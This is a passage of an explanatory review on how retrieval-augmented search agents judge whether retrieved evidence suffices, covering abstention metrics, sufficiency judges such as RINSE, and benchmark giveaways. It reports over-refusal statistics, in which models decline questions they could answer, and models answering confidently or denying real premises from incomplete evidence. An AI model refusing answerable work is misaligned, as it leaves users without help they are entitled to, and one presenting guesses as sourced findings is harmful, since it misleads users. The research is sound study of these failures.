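# Calibrated abstention and awareness of missing evidence in retrieval-augmented language model agents

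## What does it mean for a searching agent to know the limits of its evidence?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to the input of a language model, which then writes an answer. This lets the model use material outside its training data, such as a company's internal reports or this week's news. A search agent is a language model that also decides what to search for, how often to search, and when to stop and answer. Either kind of system may find only part of the information a question requires and still answer confidently.

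The phrase "knows the limits of its evidence" describes how a searching agent behaves. The agent answers when its evidence supports an answer, and otherwise searches again or abstains. Whether it is aware of doing so is a separate question.

### From question to answer

Take the question "When was the director of Parasite born?", meaning the 2019 South Korean film. Suppose that three passages in the collection bear on it:

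- the director passage: Bong Joon-ho directed Parasite;
- the birth passage: Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969;
- the award passage: Parasite won the Academy Award for Best Picture.

This is a multi-hop question, because the answer combines facts from two passages.

Many RAG systems find passages by semantic search, which compares meanings rather than exact words. Microsoft describes the steps in its documentation for Azure AI Search. An embedding model converts every passage in advance into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too. The search engine scores passages by how close their vectors are to the question's vector, often using the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the k best, where the developer sets k.

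The software then adds those k passages to the question, and the language model writes its answer from the combined text. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, denotes the probability that a model assigns to answer y for question x as P(y | x) without retrieval and P(y | x, d) with a retrieved passage d. The same trained weights compute both, so the model's parametric knowledge (what it can recall from training) still influences the answer after retrieval.

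Working systems add steps around this core. Dong, Sharma and colleagues, in *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, divide the pipeline into five stages: deciding whether to retrieve, rewriting the query, retrieving, tidying the results, and generating the answer.

The basic search step has no way to return nothing. Microsoft notes that vector queries "always return k results" as long as the index holds at least k documents, however poor the match. If k is three and a user searches a collection of cooking recipes for the birth date of the director of Parasite, the search will return three recipes. The scores do not reveal the problem either. Azure computes a cosine score as 1 / (1 + d), where d is one minus the cosine, so a passage whose vector points in the opposite direction to the question's still scores 0.333.

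A developer can discard search results that score below a threshold, but choosing the threshold is hard. *Matching Meaning at Scale* (2026), an evaluation of semantic search over eighteenth-century texts, found that the scores of good and poor matches overlapped too much for any single threshold to work, and that the useful threshold varied drastically between queries. Eighteenth-century texts are an unusual collection, but the problem does not seem specific to them.

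So the model always receives some text and has to judge from the text itself whether it is enough to answer the question. For the Parasite question, there are three cases.

| Retrieval | Passages returned | What they establish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | director, birth | Bong Joon-ho directed the film and was born in 1969 | nothing |
| Partial | director, award | Bong Joon-ho directed the film | his birth year |
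| Irrelevant | award only | the film won an award | the director and his birth year |

The partial case arises naturally. The question and the award passage both contain the film's title, Parasite, but the birth passage does not, so a search that ranks by similarity to the question may well rank the award passage higher. Dong and colleagues cite a surprising finding from the literature that the relevance of retrieved passages correlates only weakly with the quality of the final answer, and that what matters is how informative the passages are.

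### What changes when the model runs the search

Early RAG systems typically retrieved once and then answered. *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrieval for agents, credits the systems WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT with turning search into an action that the model can repeat after looking at what it has found. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a study of small search agents, defines the resulting loop as a series of steps in which the model generates a thought (a plan for its next move), then an action, and receives an observation. The two main actions are sending a query to the search tool and giving an answer, which ends the loop.

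In a good run on the Parasite question, the agent searches for the film's director and gets the director passage. That passage gives it a name that was not in the question, so it can search for "Bong Joon-ho birth year", a query much closer to the birth passage than the original question was. It reads 1969 in the birth passage, answers and stops searching.

The loop repairs some partial retrievals, but it also adds a decision. A one-shot system can only answer or decline, while an agent can also search again, so someone or something has to decide when another search is no longer worthwhile. If the query about Bong's birth year returns two more passages about awards, the agent may need a better query, or the collection may have no biography of him. The search tool returns its top results in both cases, so the agent can't distinguish them just by whether it gets results.

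### Memory, retrieved text, and the four combinations

The limits of a RAG system depend on both the retrieved passages and the model's own memory, since the model can draw on either to answer. In *Divide-Then-Align*, a paper on training models to decline to answer, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sort questions by whether each source holds the answer. They test memory by asking the model each question several times without passages and checking whether the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold. They test the retrieved text by asking GPT-4o whether the passages contain or directly imply the correct answer. A question falls within the system's knowledge boundary, the line between what it can and cannot answer reliably, if it passes at least one of these tests.

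| Memory holds the answer | Retrieved text holds the answer | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | answer |
| no | yes | answer from the text |
| yes | no | disputed: answer from memory, or abstain |
| no | no | search again if possible, otherwise abstain |

The share of questions that fall in the disputed cell varies widely between datasets. Using Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, Sun and colleagues placed 1,978 of 11,108 trivia questions there (18%), but only 105 of 3,605 from Natural Questions, another standard dataset (3%). Current models remember more, so the share is probably larger now.

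The division fits single-fact questions better than it fits the Parasite question. Sun and colleagues' formula counts the text as holding the answer if any one passage contains it. The birth passage meets this test because it contains "1969", even though it doesn't connect Bong with the film. A model might also remember Bong's birth year but not who directed Parasite. Given the director passage, it could answer correctly, although neither source held the whole answer. The real boundary can therefore include multi-hop questions that neither source could answer alone.

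Researchers disagree about what a system should give its user when the answer is in the model's memory but not in the retrieved documents. Sun and colleagues hold that the model should rely on its memory in that case. *PAIRS* (2025), a paper on selective retrieval, includes an example that supports this view. The question required comparing the birth dates of Am Rong and the film-maker Ava DuVernay. The search returned only DuVernay's year, 1972, and the standard RAG system answered wrongly. Working from memory, the model recalled both dates and answered correctly.

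Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, that the model should refuse to answer if the documents are insufficient, regardless of what it remembers. They concede in a footnote that in many applications the model is expected to use its memory.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, set a stricter standard still. They put 1,000 factual questions to three commercial RAG products, and for the 18 questions whose answers were not in the document collection, they counted any answer as a violation, even a true one. They argue that customers buy such a product expecting it to answer from their documents or say that it cannot, and that a product which falls back on memory when memory is right will also do so when memory is wrong. Their results support this. Over three runs, the products answered these 18 questions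 74 times and were right 45 times (61%), while across all the questions they answered, they were right at least 97% of the time. Eighteen questions is a small sample, and all three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

A gap between 61% and 97% is a good reason for an agent not to present a recollection as a finding, but a weaker reason for it to stay silent. The reply "1969, from memory; the documents do not give the date" would serve most people who ask about Parasite, though Do Rosario and colleagues would score it as a violation. The strict rule looks right for a firm asking about its own contracts, where the model's memory can't help.

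### Abstention, over-refusal and calibration

Abstention means withholding a definite answer, for example by saying that the evidence does not settle the question. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) treat it as a spectrum from a plain "I don't know" to replies that decline to answer but still offer a guess. They also include refusals on ethical grounds, which have little to do with missing evidence. With the partial retrieval above, a useful abstention would be "Bong Joon-ho directed Parasite, but these passages do not give his year of birth."

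Over-refusal is abstaining on a question that the system could have answered correctly. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when every retrieved passage was irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions that they could have answered correctly from memory.

Counting outcomes makes the trade-off visible. Imagine a system that faces 100 questions, 70 of them within its knowledge boundary and 30 outside it.

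| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the boundary | 56 | 4 | 10 | 70 |
| Outside the boundary | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| All questions | 56 | 24 | 20 | 100 |

- Answer rate (the share of questions answered, which many papers call "coverage"): (56 + 24) / 100 = 80%.
- Accuracy among answered questions: 56 / 80 = 70%.
- Over-refusal: 10 / 70 = 14%.

The over-refusal rate uses Zhou and colleagues' formula, which divides by the number of questions the system could have answered. It is therefore not the same as the overall abstention rate of 20%.

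A more cautious version of the system gets 45 questions right and 2 wrong within the boundary and abstains on 23; outside, it gives 3 wrong answers and abstains on 27. Accuracy among answered questions rises to 45 / 50, or 90%, but the answer rate drops to 50% and over-refusal rises to 23 / 70, or 33%. Which version is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the bolder version wins by 56 points to 45. Under the rule used by do Rosario and colleagues, which subtracts four points for each wrong answer, the bolder version scores 56 − 96 = −40 and the cautious one 45 − 20 = +25.

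Reporting only one of these figures can hide most of what a buyer would want to know. Do Rosario and colleagues tested three products with nearly the same accuracy on the questions they answered, 97.0% to 98.0%, but the products abstained on 0.2%, 3.3% and 11.1% of questions. In pilot runs, a third of the failures of the researchers' own product were unnecessary abstentions, where the retrieved text contained the answer.

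Over-refusal also depends on the dispute about memory, so two papers can report very different rates for identical behaviour. Suppose that 10 of the 70 answerable questions in the table are answerable from memory alone, and that the system abstained on 8 of them. Over-refusal is the 14% above on Sun and colleagues' view, but on Song and colleagues' view those 8 abstentions are correct, which leaves 2 mistaken refusals out of 60 questions, or 3%.

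A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 80% confidence has a squared difference of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

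Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the majority as one measure of confidence. On an English test set with a Llama model, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.127 with no passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 with one supporting passage among nine irrelevant ones. These were small open models, and the scores exclude questions that the models refused. Still, it is discouraging that confidence was least reliable when the search had failed, since that is when a system most needs it.

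To abstain well, a system must assign lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, and good calibration alone does not ensure this. If the system in the table attached 70% confidence to each of its 80 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user could not tell from the scores which 24 were wrong.

### Not knowing, not having found, and there being no answer

The words "I don't know" can cover three different situations, and they call for different responses.

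*Not knowing* means that a fact is missing from the model's memory, which is normal for obscure facts. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested models on a bank of facts and found that each lacked between 67% and 93% of them, depending on the language. Models from different families also lacked largely the same facts, so asking a second model is a poor substitute for searching. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates what a particular model does not know from what no human knows; a search can help only with the former.

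*Having no answer* is a property of the question. "When was the woman who directed Parasite born?" has no correct answer because a man directed it, and a good reply corrects the premise. Tests with deliberately unanswerable questions go back to SQuAD 2.0. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced this dataset, adding over 50,000 unanswerable questions written to look answerable. A strong system that had scored 86% on the earlier version scored 66% on the new one. "Unanswerable" there meant only that the given paragraph did not support an answer, which is a much weaker condition than having no answer at all.

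A model can mistake a gap in its documents for evidence that a question's premise is false. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about additions to the video game Minecraft that came after the document collection's cut-off date. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is four). The retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, because a thing can exist without appearing in the available sources. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, count refuting the question as a form of abstention. When Thakur and colleagues rescored denials as abstentions,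 their findings about retrieval held, but those about reasoning modes and model release dates changed.

When a search doesn't find a passage, the collection may lack it or the retriever may have missed it. Thakur and colleagues could measure how often the retriever missed passages because they knew which passage each answerable question came from. That passage was among the five results for 91.0% of 700 questions, so for about 63 questions it was in the collection but never reached the model. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 questions labelled unanswerable in two datasets. It separates questions whose answers were in web articles that the retrieval had missed from those that were ill-defined or rested on a false premise.

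A model cannot tell from its input alone whether a passage is absent because the retriever missed it or because it does not exist. Common evaluation metrics don't detect these gaps either. *Re:CAP* (2026), a paper on auditing retrieval in working RAG systems, points out that these metrics score whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved passages and whether those passages are relevant. An answer can pass both tests and still be substantively incomplete, because the metrics don't cover what the retriever failed to return.

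## When are retrieved passages enough to answer, and can this be checked?

A system needs a definition of complete evidence to detect when evidence is incomplete. Much early work on retrieval instead measured relevance, which it defined in several ways or not at all. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition of complete evidence that software can apply while a user waits for a reply, and later work on checking evidence builds on it.

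### What "sufficient" means

The retrieved passages, or context, are sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it works on questions that have no answer key.

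By this test, the director and birth passages are sufficient evidence for the Parasite question, but the director and award passages are not, even though both are about the film.

Relevance is therefore a weaker property than sufficiency. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage explaining that a 404 error means a missing web page is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory. The paper's example of a sufficient passage identifies it as CERN.

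Another related idea, entailment, tests whether the passages support a known answer. Passages that entail an answer are sufficient, but sufficient passages may not entail the known answer. If the birth passage misprinted Bong's birth year as 1959, the evidence would still be sufficient because it yields a definite answer, but it would not entail the correct one.

Sufficient evidence can be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test that replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and treats abstention as the only right response. The altered passage can still be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. A checker that reads only the question and the passages is unlikely to catch the error, so a sufficiency check does not replace checking the sources.

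The definition comes with rules for harder cases:

- **Multi-hop questions.** A reader may combine facts but not invent connections. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the passages add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
- **Ambiguous questions.** The passages must separate the possible readings and answer the one intended. If one Mia from New York plays basketball and another from California plays volleyball, passages that state both facts are sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?"
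- **Ambiguous passages.** "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille does.

The last example relies on knowing that no train runs from Texas to France. Joren and colleagues reasonably call the conclusion "almost certain", but whether an answer only combines the given facts or adds new ones is partly a matter of judgement.

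### An automatic judge

Joren and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer about 1,450 questions from three benchmarks. To test the judge, they first labelled 115 cases by hand, including many where the passages contained the right names but not the answer. They prompted the judge to list the sub-questions that lead to an answer, work through them, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

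Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels in 93.0% of cases when the prompt included one worked example, and in 87.0% without it. A trained entailment model, which also received the correct answers, scored 82.6%. As the definition predicts, it was usually right when it marked evidence as sufficient, but it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient cases. Searching the passages for the correct answer scored 80.9%.

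With only 115 cases, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. The judge may also be too strict on multi-hop questions. Joren and colleagues used only questions that the multi-hop benchmark MuSiQue marks as answerable from the supplied passages, yet the judge rated the evidence insufficient for 55.4% of them. Either the judge or the benchmark must be wrong about many of these questions.

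Some later judges also list what is missing. *S2G-RAG* (2026) prompts its judge to return the gaps along with the verdict. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a similar component in a Google product.

### How models behaved when the evidence fell short

Adding retrieved passages made three models from 2024 abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that has received the answer no longer needs to abstain. The 100% figure also matches the one for FreshQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers change over time, where declining to answer from memory is sensible.

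The problem is clearer on the 115 hand-labelled cases, where 63 had sufficient evidence and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

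Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost never wrong when the retrieved passages were sufficient, but it was wrong more than a third of the time when they weren't. A user who had seen it answer only from sufficient passages could have predicted very little about its behaviour when they were insufficient.

Rashtchian and Juan report a larger difference for Google's smaller Gemma model, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. But the 66.1% covers only the questions whose retrieved passages were insufficient, not the full set used for the 10.2%. Those questions are probably harder, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase.

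In Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test of 27 mostly newer models, a single retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. Premise denials fell from 32.4% of responses without passages to 13.8% with them. The rise in abstention is compatible with the earlier finding, which seems to point the other way. Joren and colleagues' abstention rates cover all questions, including those that the passages answered, while Thakur and colleagues' rate covers only questions that the models should decline.

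That is real progress, but the average model still fails on more than four in ten unanswerable questions. Allowing up to two further rounds of retrieval lowered correct abstention to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on the answerable questions.

### Right answers from insufficient evidence

Joren and colleagues argue against abstaining whenever the judge rates the evidence as insufficient, because the strongest models in their study still answered correctly 35–62% of the time in such cases.

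The correct answers had several likely causes. Some questions offered only two options, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. Sometimes the model already knew the answer. In other cases, the passages supplied part of a chain of facts and the model's memory supplied the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model that remembered the roles could answer the question. Mistakes by the judge also contributed.

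Joren and colleagues think that prior knowledge explains most of these answers. They also found many correct answers after removing the questions that the model could answer without passages, which suggests that incomplete passages often help. The exact range is somewhat doubtful, because the same families of models were right only 10–23% of the time on the hand-labelled cases with insufficient evidence. The gap may exist because those cases were deliberately difficult, but a judge that wrongly marks sufficient evidence as insufficient would also inflate the higher figures.

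Their alternative to a blanket rule combines a yes-or-no sufficiency label from FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper judge, with the model's own confidence in its answer. To measure an open model's confidence, they sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether each was correct. That many queries would be expensive with commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.

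A logistic regression turns the two signals into an estimated probability that the answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency.

The weights a, b and c come from fitting the formula to past answers. The system abstains when the estimated risk exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off improves accuracy but reduces the share of questions the system answers.

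Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on answered questions by up to 2–10% over confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA, another multi-hop benchmark, when the system answered only its safest questions. It exceeded 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the system answered about 70% of questions. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, where the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero.

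The cheap judge may have limited the method's performance. It read the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the evidence as sufficient if any one chunk was sufficient. If the director passage and the birth passage fell into different chunks, it would have had to reject both chunks.

### Telling a model to abstain is not enough

A simpler remedy is to instruct the model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents do not contain the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested this instruction on 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without.

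The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. The larger Qwen3-32B answered more of the insufficient cases than Qwen3-14B (48.7% against 40.7%), but refused fewer of the sufficient ones (11.7% against 27.0%).

None of these is a frontier model, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. They matter for anyone running a small model locally, which is common with private documents.

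Chen and colleagues conclude that the check should happen before the model writes anything. They argue that whether passages contain an answer depends on the question and the passages, not on the model that reads them. A separate checker could therefore work with any model, including one that customers can use only through an API and cannot retrain.

### Tests that give away the answer

To test such a checker, researchers need pairs of cases that differ in whether the passages are sufficient and, ideally, in nothing else. Chen and colleagues build these pairs in three ways, which they illustrate with the Parasite question.

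| Construction | Question | Passages | What is missing | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | When was the director born? | director, birth | nothing | none |
| Deletion | When was the director born? | director | birth year | fewer passages |
| Substitution | When was the director born? | director, award | birth year | patterns in the replacement passage |
| Question swap | Where was the director born? | director, birth | birthplace | wording of the question |

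A scorer can do well on a test of sufficiency by using superficial cues, without judging the evidence. Chen and colleagues measured how well such cues work by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a scorer gives the sufficient case the higher score, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. On IIRC, a benchmark of questions with incomplete information, a scorer that only counted the passages reached 0.891. On SQuAD 2.0, a scorer that counted how many of the question's words appear in the passage reached 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written those questions about the passage.

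Replacing a needed passage with another keeps the number of passages fixed, but the replacement tends to share few words with the question. In HotpotQA pairs, the needed passage typically contained 44.8% of the question's words and its replacement only 4.6%, with rare words weighted more heavily. A scorer that looked for the passage with the least overlap scored 0.941 at telling the two sets of passages apart. Adding the same 20 passages to both sets hid this cue and cut the score to 0.510. But a simple classifier that saw the passages without the question still scored 0.743, so other signs of the substitution remained.

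A subtler kind of substitution changes a name inside a passage instead of replacing the passage. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that simple word-based classifiers fail to detect this reliably. On MuSiQue, such a classifier scored 0.922 when the test builders had deleted one step of the chain, but 0.568 when they had altered a name. The alteration can still be detected in other ways, because the new name may not fit the surrounding text. On HotpotQA, a scorer that measured only how probable each passage's wording was, without following the chain between passages, reached 0.997.

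Han and colleagues therefore added a control. In the Parasite example, changing "Bong Joon-ho" to another name in only the birth passage breaks the chain, while making the same change in both passages edits the text but keeps the chain intact. A checker that relies on the evidence should lower its score for the broken chain but not for the intact one. On a new set of 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, five of six trained checkers responded more strongly to the edit than to the break. The control is imperfect because it edits two passages while the broken version edits only one, but the result is a serious reason for caution about near-perfect scores.

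Training on easy examples can do more harm than testing on them. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained fact-checking models to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A model that learned the last label from empty placeholders recognised all new placeholders, but none of 54 human-checked cases where the evidence was related to the claim yet incomplete. Training on near-misses instead raised the success rate on those cases to about 69%.

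### How RINSE scores evidence

Chen and colleagues' checker, RINSE, combines three scorers, which they call readers. Each is designed to detect a different way that evidence can be insufficient, and none generates an answer.

The *content reader* looks for parts of the question that no passage addresses. It cuts the question into short overlapping windows and finds the best match for each in the passages, using word overlap and a small model that rates relevance. If the birth passage is missing from the Parasite example, the part of the question about birth loses its best match.

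The *span reader* is a 125-million-parameter model that looks for text that could answer the question. In each passage, it compares its best candidate phrase with the option "no answer here", then keeps the largest difference across passages. It can detect passages that discuss the right topic but contain no answer.

The *latent reader* handles evidence that is sufficient only in combination. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model processes the question and up to five passages together, and RINSE takes a vector of the model's internal activations after the last token. During training, Chen and colleagues computed the average difference between such vectors for sufficient and insufficient evidence. The reader measures how far the new vector points in the direction of that difference.

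For a question q and a set of passages E, RINSE adds the three results:

s(q, E) = Σᵣ [hᵣ(q, E) − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ] / σᵣ

Here hᵣ is the raw score from reader r, and |E| is the number of passages. Raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, so the formula subtracts cᵣ(|E|), the score expected from reader r for a set of that size. It then uses μᵣ and σᵣ, the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in the training data, to put the readers on a common scale. Suppose the span reader gives five passages a raw score of 2.1, the expected score for five passages is 1.5, μ is 0 and σ is 0.4. The span reader then contributes (2.1 − 1.5 − 0) / 0.4 = 1.5 to the total. All three readers have equal weight.

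Chen and colleagues compared RINSE with GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model given Joren and colleagues' judge prompt. For each test dataset, they fitted RINSE's content reader, latent reader and scaling without using that dataset.

| Dataset | Type of pair | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | question swap | 0.684 | 0.799 |
| IIRC | the dataset's own labels | 0.926 | 0.813 |
| NeoQA | deletion | 0.773 | 0.676 |
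| HotpotQA | substitution | 0.853 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | substitution | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| New Wikipedia articles | question swap | 0.973 | 0.864 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.784 |

The best earlier method averaged 0.746. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, which is fast enough to run on every query.

The comparison with the frontier model is less decisive than the averages suggest. GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels, which tied on 26–57% of pairs. Each tie earned half a point, so a model that ties on 40% of pairs can score at most 0.80. RINSE's continuous score rarely ties. RINSE may also have benefited from surface cues, since on IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, it scored 0.773 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.774.

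In a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues used the output of two ordinary search methods, taking 3,149 cases in which one method had found all the needed passages and the other had not. RINSE averaged 0.813, GPT-6 Luna 0.800, and the best earlier method 0.674. This suggests that a small local checker can roughly match a frontier model's yes-or-no verdicts on this task with a tiny fraction of the computation.

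### A good ranking does not supply a threshold

Pairwise accuracy compares cases that share a question, passage or source article. But a deployed system receives one question with one set of passages, and must decide whether the score is high enough to answer.

Suppose a checker gives one question a score of 3 with sufficient evidence and 2 with insufficient evidence, and gives another question scores of 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But no single threshold separates sufficient from insufficient evidence across both questions, because the first question's insufficient evidence scores higher than the second question's sufficient evidence.

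Whoever deploys RINSE chooses its threshold. With a threshold set from training data, placing RINSE in front of the 12 small models reduced the average share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. In a set with equal numbers of each kind of case, RINSE would block about three answers on sufficient evidence for every five it blocked on insufficient evidence. That is a modest gain for a checker with a pairwise accuracy above 0.8. A better threshold might improve it, and the right one depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

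### Should a remembered answer count as a success?

Even a perfect checker would not settle the dispute over whether a system should answer from memory when its passages fall short.

The argument for answering anyway is that people want true answers, and a strict rule discards many of them. The loss is greatest for well-known facts. *RARE* (2026) reports that on general Wikipedia questions, retrieval added only about 7 percentage points to the accuracy that GPT-5 Mini reached from memory. In one group of finance questions where retrieval had missed needed passages, the model still answered 24.9% correctly. Thakur and colleagues found that a prompt restricting models to the supplied passages made them decline many questions they could have answered. Incomplete passages can also supply a step that the model cannot fill in from memory, as with the actress's sitcom role, and a strict rule discards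 those answers too.

However, counting remembered answers as successes can hide that a system isn't using its documents. Do Rosario and colleagues found that the product built on Google's Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 trials where the documents lacked the answer, and was right in 33. It also had the highest overall accuracy of the three products, at 96.8%, so a buyer comparing them by accuracy would have chosen the one that almost never abstained. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a similar effect in scientific question answering, where frontier models generally scored better on similarity to reference answers because they drew on memory rather than on the retrieved text.

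The risk is greatest when the model can't answer from memory. NeoQA consists of invented news stories, so no model can have learned the answers beforehand. Chen and colleagues used it to test four methods that judge evidence by examining an answer the model has already generated, for example by the model's confidence in it. All four scored between 0.503 and 0.520, close to chance, while RINSE scored 0.773. The answers came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might do better. Still, this is the best evidence that a model's confidence in an answer can be useless for judging whether its documents support that answer. Chen and colleagues also argue that rewarding correct answers during training teaches a model to recognise what it already knows, regardless of what its passages contain.

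Both sides describe real drawbacks, and much of the dispute depends on how often remembered answers are right and how much harm a wrong one does. In the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient evidence, GPT-4o answered 20 times and was right 12 times (60%), while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 times and was right 5 times (19%). If a wrong answer is penalized as much as a right one is rewarded, GPT-4o does better to answer and Gemini 1.5 Pro to abstain. Under do Rosario and colleagues' rule, the penalty is four times the reward, so answering is worthwhile only when the answer is at least 80% likely to be right, and both models should have abstained on average.

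A system could sometimes do better than either blanket policy if it could identify whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. Zhou and colleagues try to infer this by measuring the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. Low uncertainty without passages suggests that the model can already answer from memory, and the change after adding them indicates what they contributed. They tested the method with ten irrelevant passages per question, so that only memory could help, and argue that it lets a model rely on its own knowledge when that knowledge is sound. However, a misleading passage can also lower uncertainty, so a drop does not prove that the passages support the answer.

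## Why do agents answer confidently from partial evidence?

Agents often answer confidently from partial evidence partly because most searches for a multi-hop question return only some of the required facts. Whether an agent then answers confidently depends on how the model responds to incomplete text, to text that only looks informative, and to its own searching.

### How often retrieval is partial

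Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how far down a retrieval ranking the required facts appear in MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of questions about 609 news articles. Each of its 2,255 answerable questions comes with a list of two to four required facts from different articles. The researchers cut the articles into 6,296 passages, ranked the passages by similarity to each question, and recorded where each required fact first appeared.

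| Passages returned | At least one required fact | All required facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

With ten passages, retrieval returned all the required facts for 19% of questions, some for 63%, and none for 18%. It did worst on the benchmark's inference questions, which require chaining facts together. It returned all the required facts for only 8% of those, so the language model received incomplete evidence for more than 90%.

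These figures describe a single similarity search. An agent that rewrites its queries should do better, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test one. The benchmark may also list facts that a model doesn't need. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from ten passages, although the passages contained every listed fact for only 28%. It therefore answered at least 32% of the questions correctly from passages missing at least one listed fact.

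### What models do with half the evidence

Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, built a statistical model for evaluating RAG systems that separates the quality of the search from the behaviour of the language model. It has three yes-or-no variables: R (the search found everything needed), A (the model abstained) and T (the answer was correct). Their joint probability follows the order of events:

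P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(T | A, R)

The middle term is the relevant one here because it gives the probability of abstaining for each search outcome. The Bayesian method estimates these probabilities together, with a margin of uncertainty for each. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show how models differ in when they abstain. The intended behavior is to answer correctly after a successful search and abstain after a failed one. On Natural Questions, with one of the search methods, three language models each answered about 24% of questions correctly, but they behaved as intended on 16%, 41% and 50% of questions.

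The partial-retrieval experiment used 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with two relevant paragraphs, and split R into three states according to whether the search found neither, one or both. The search returned five paragraphs per question. Depending on the search method, it found exactly one relevant paragraph for 47% to 56% of questions. The table gives the results for the method that combined keyword and semantic search, which found neither for 23% of questions, one for 56% and both for 21%.

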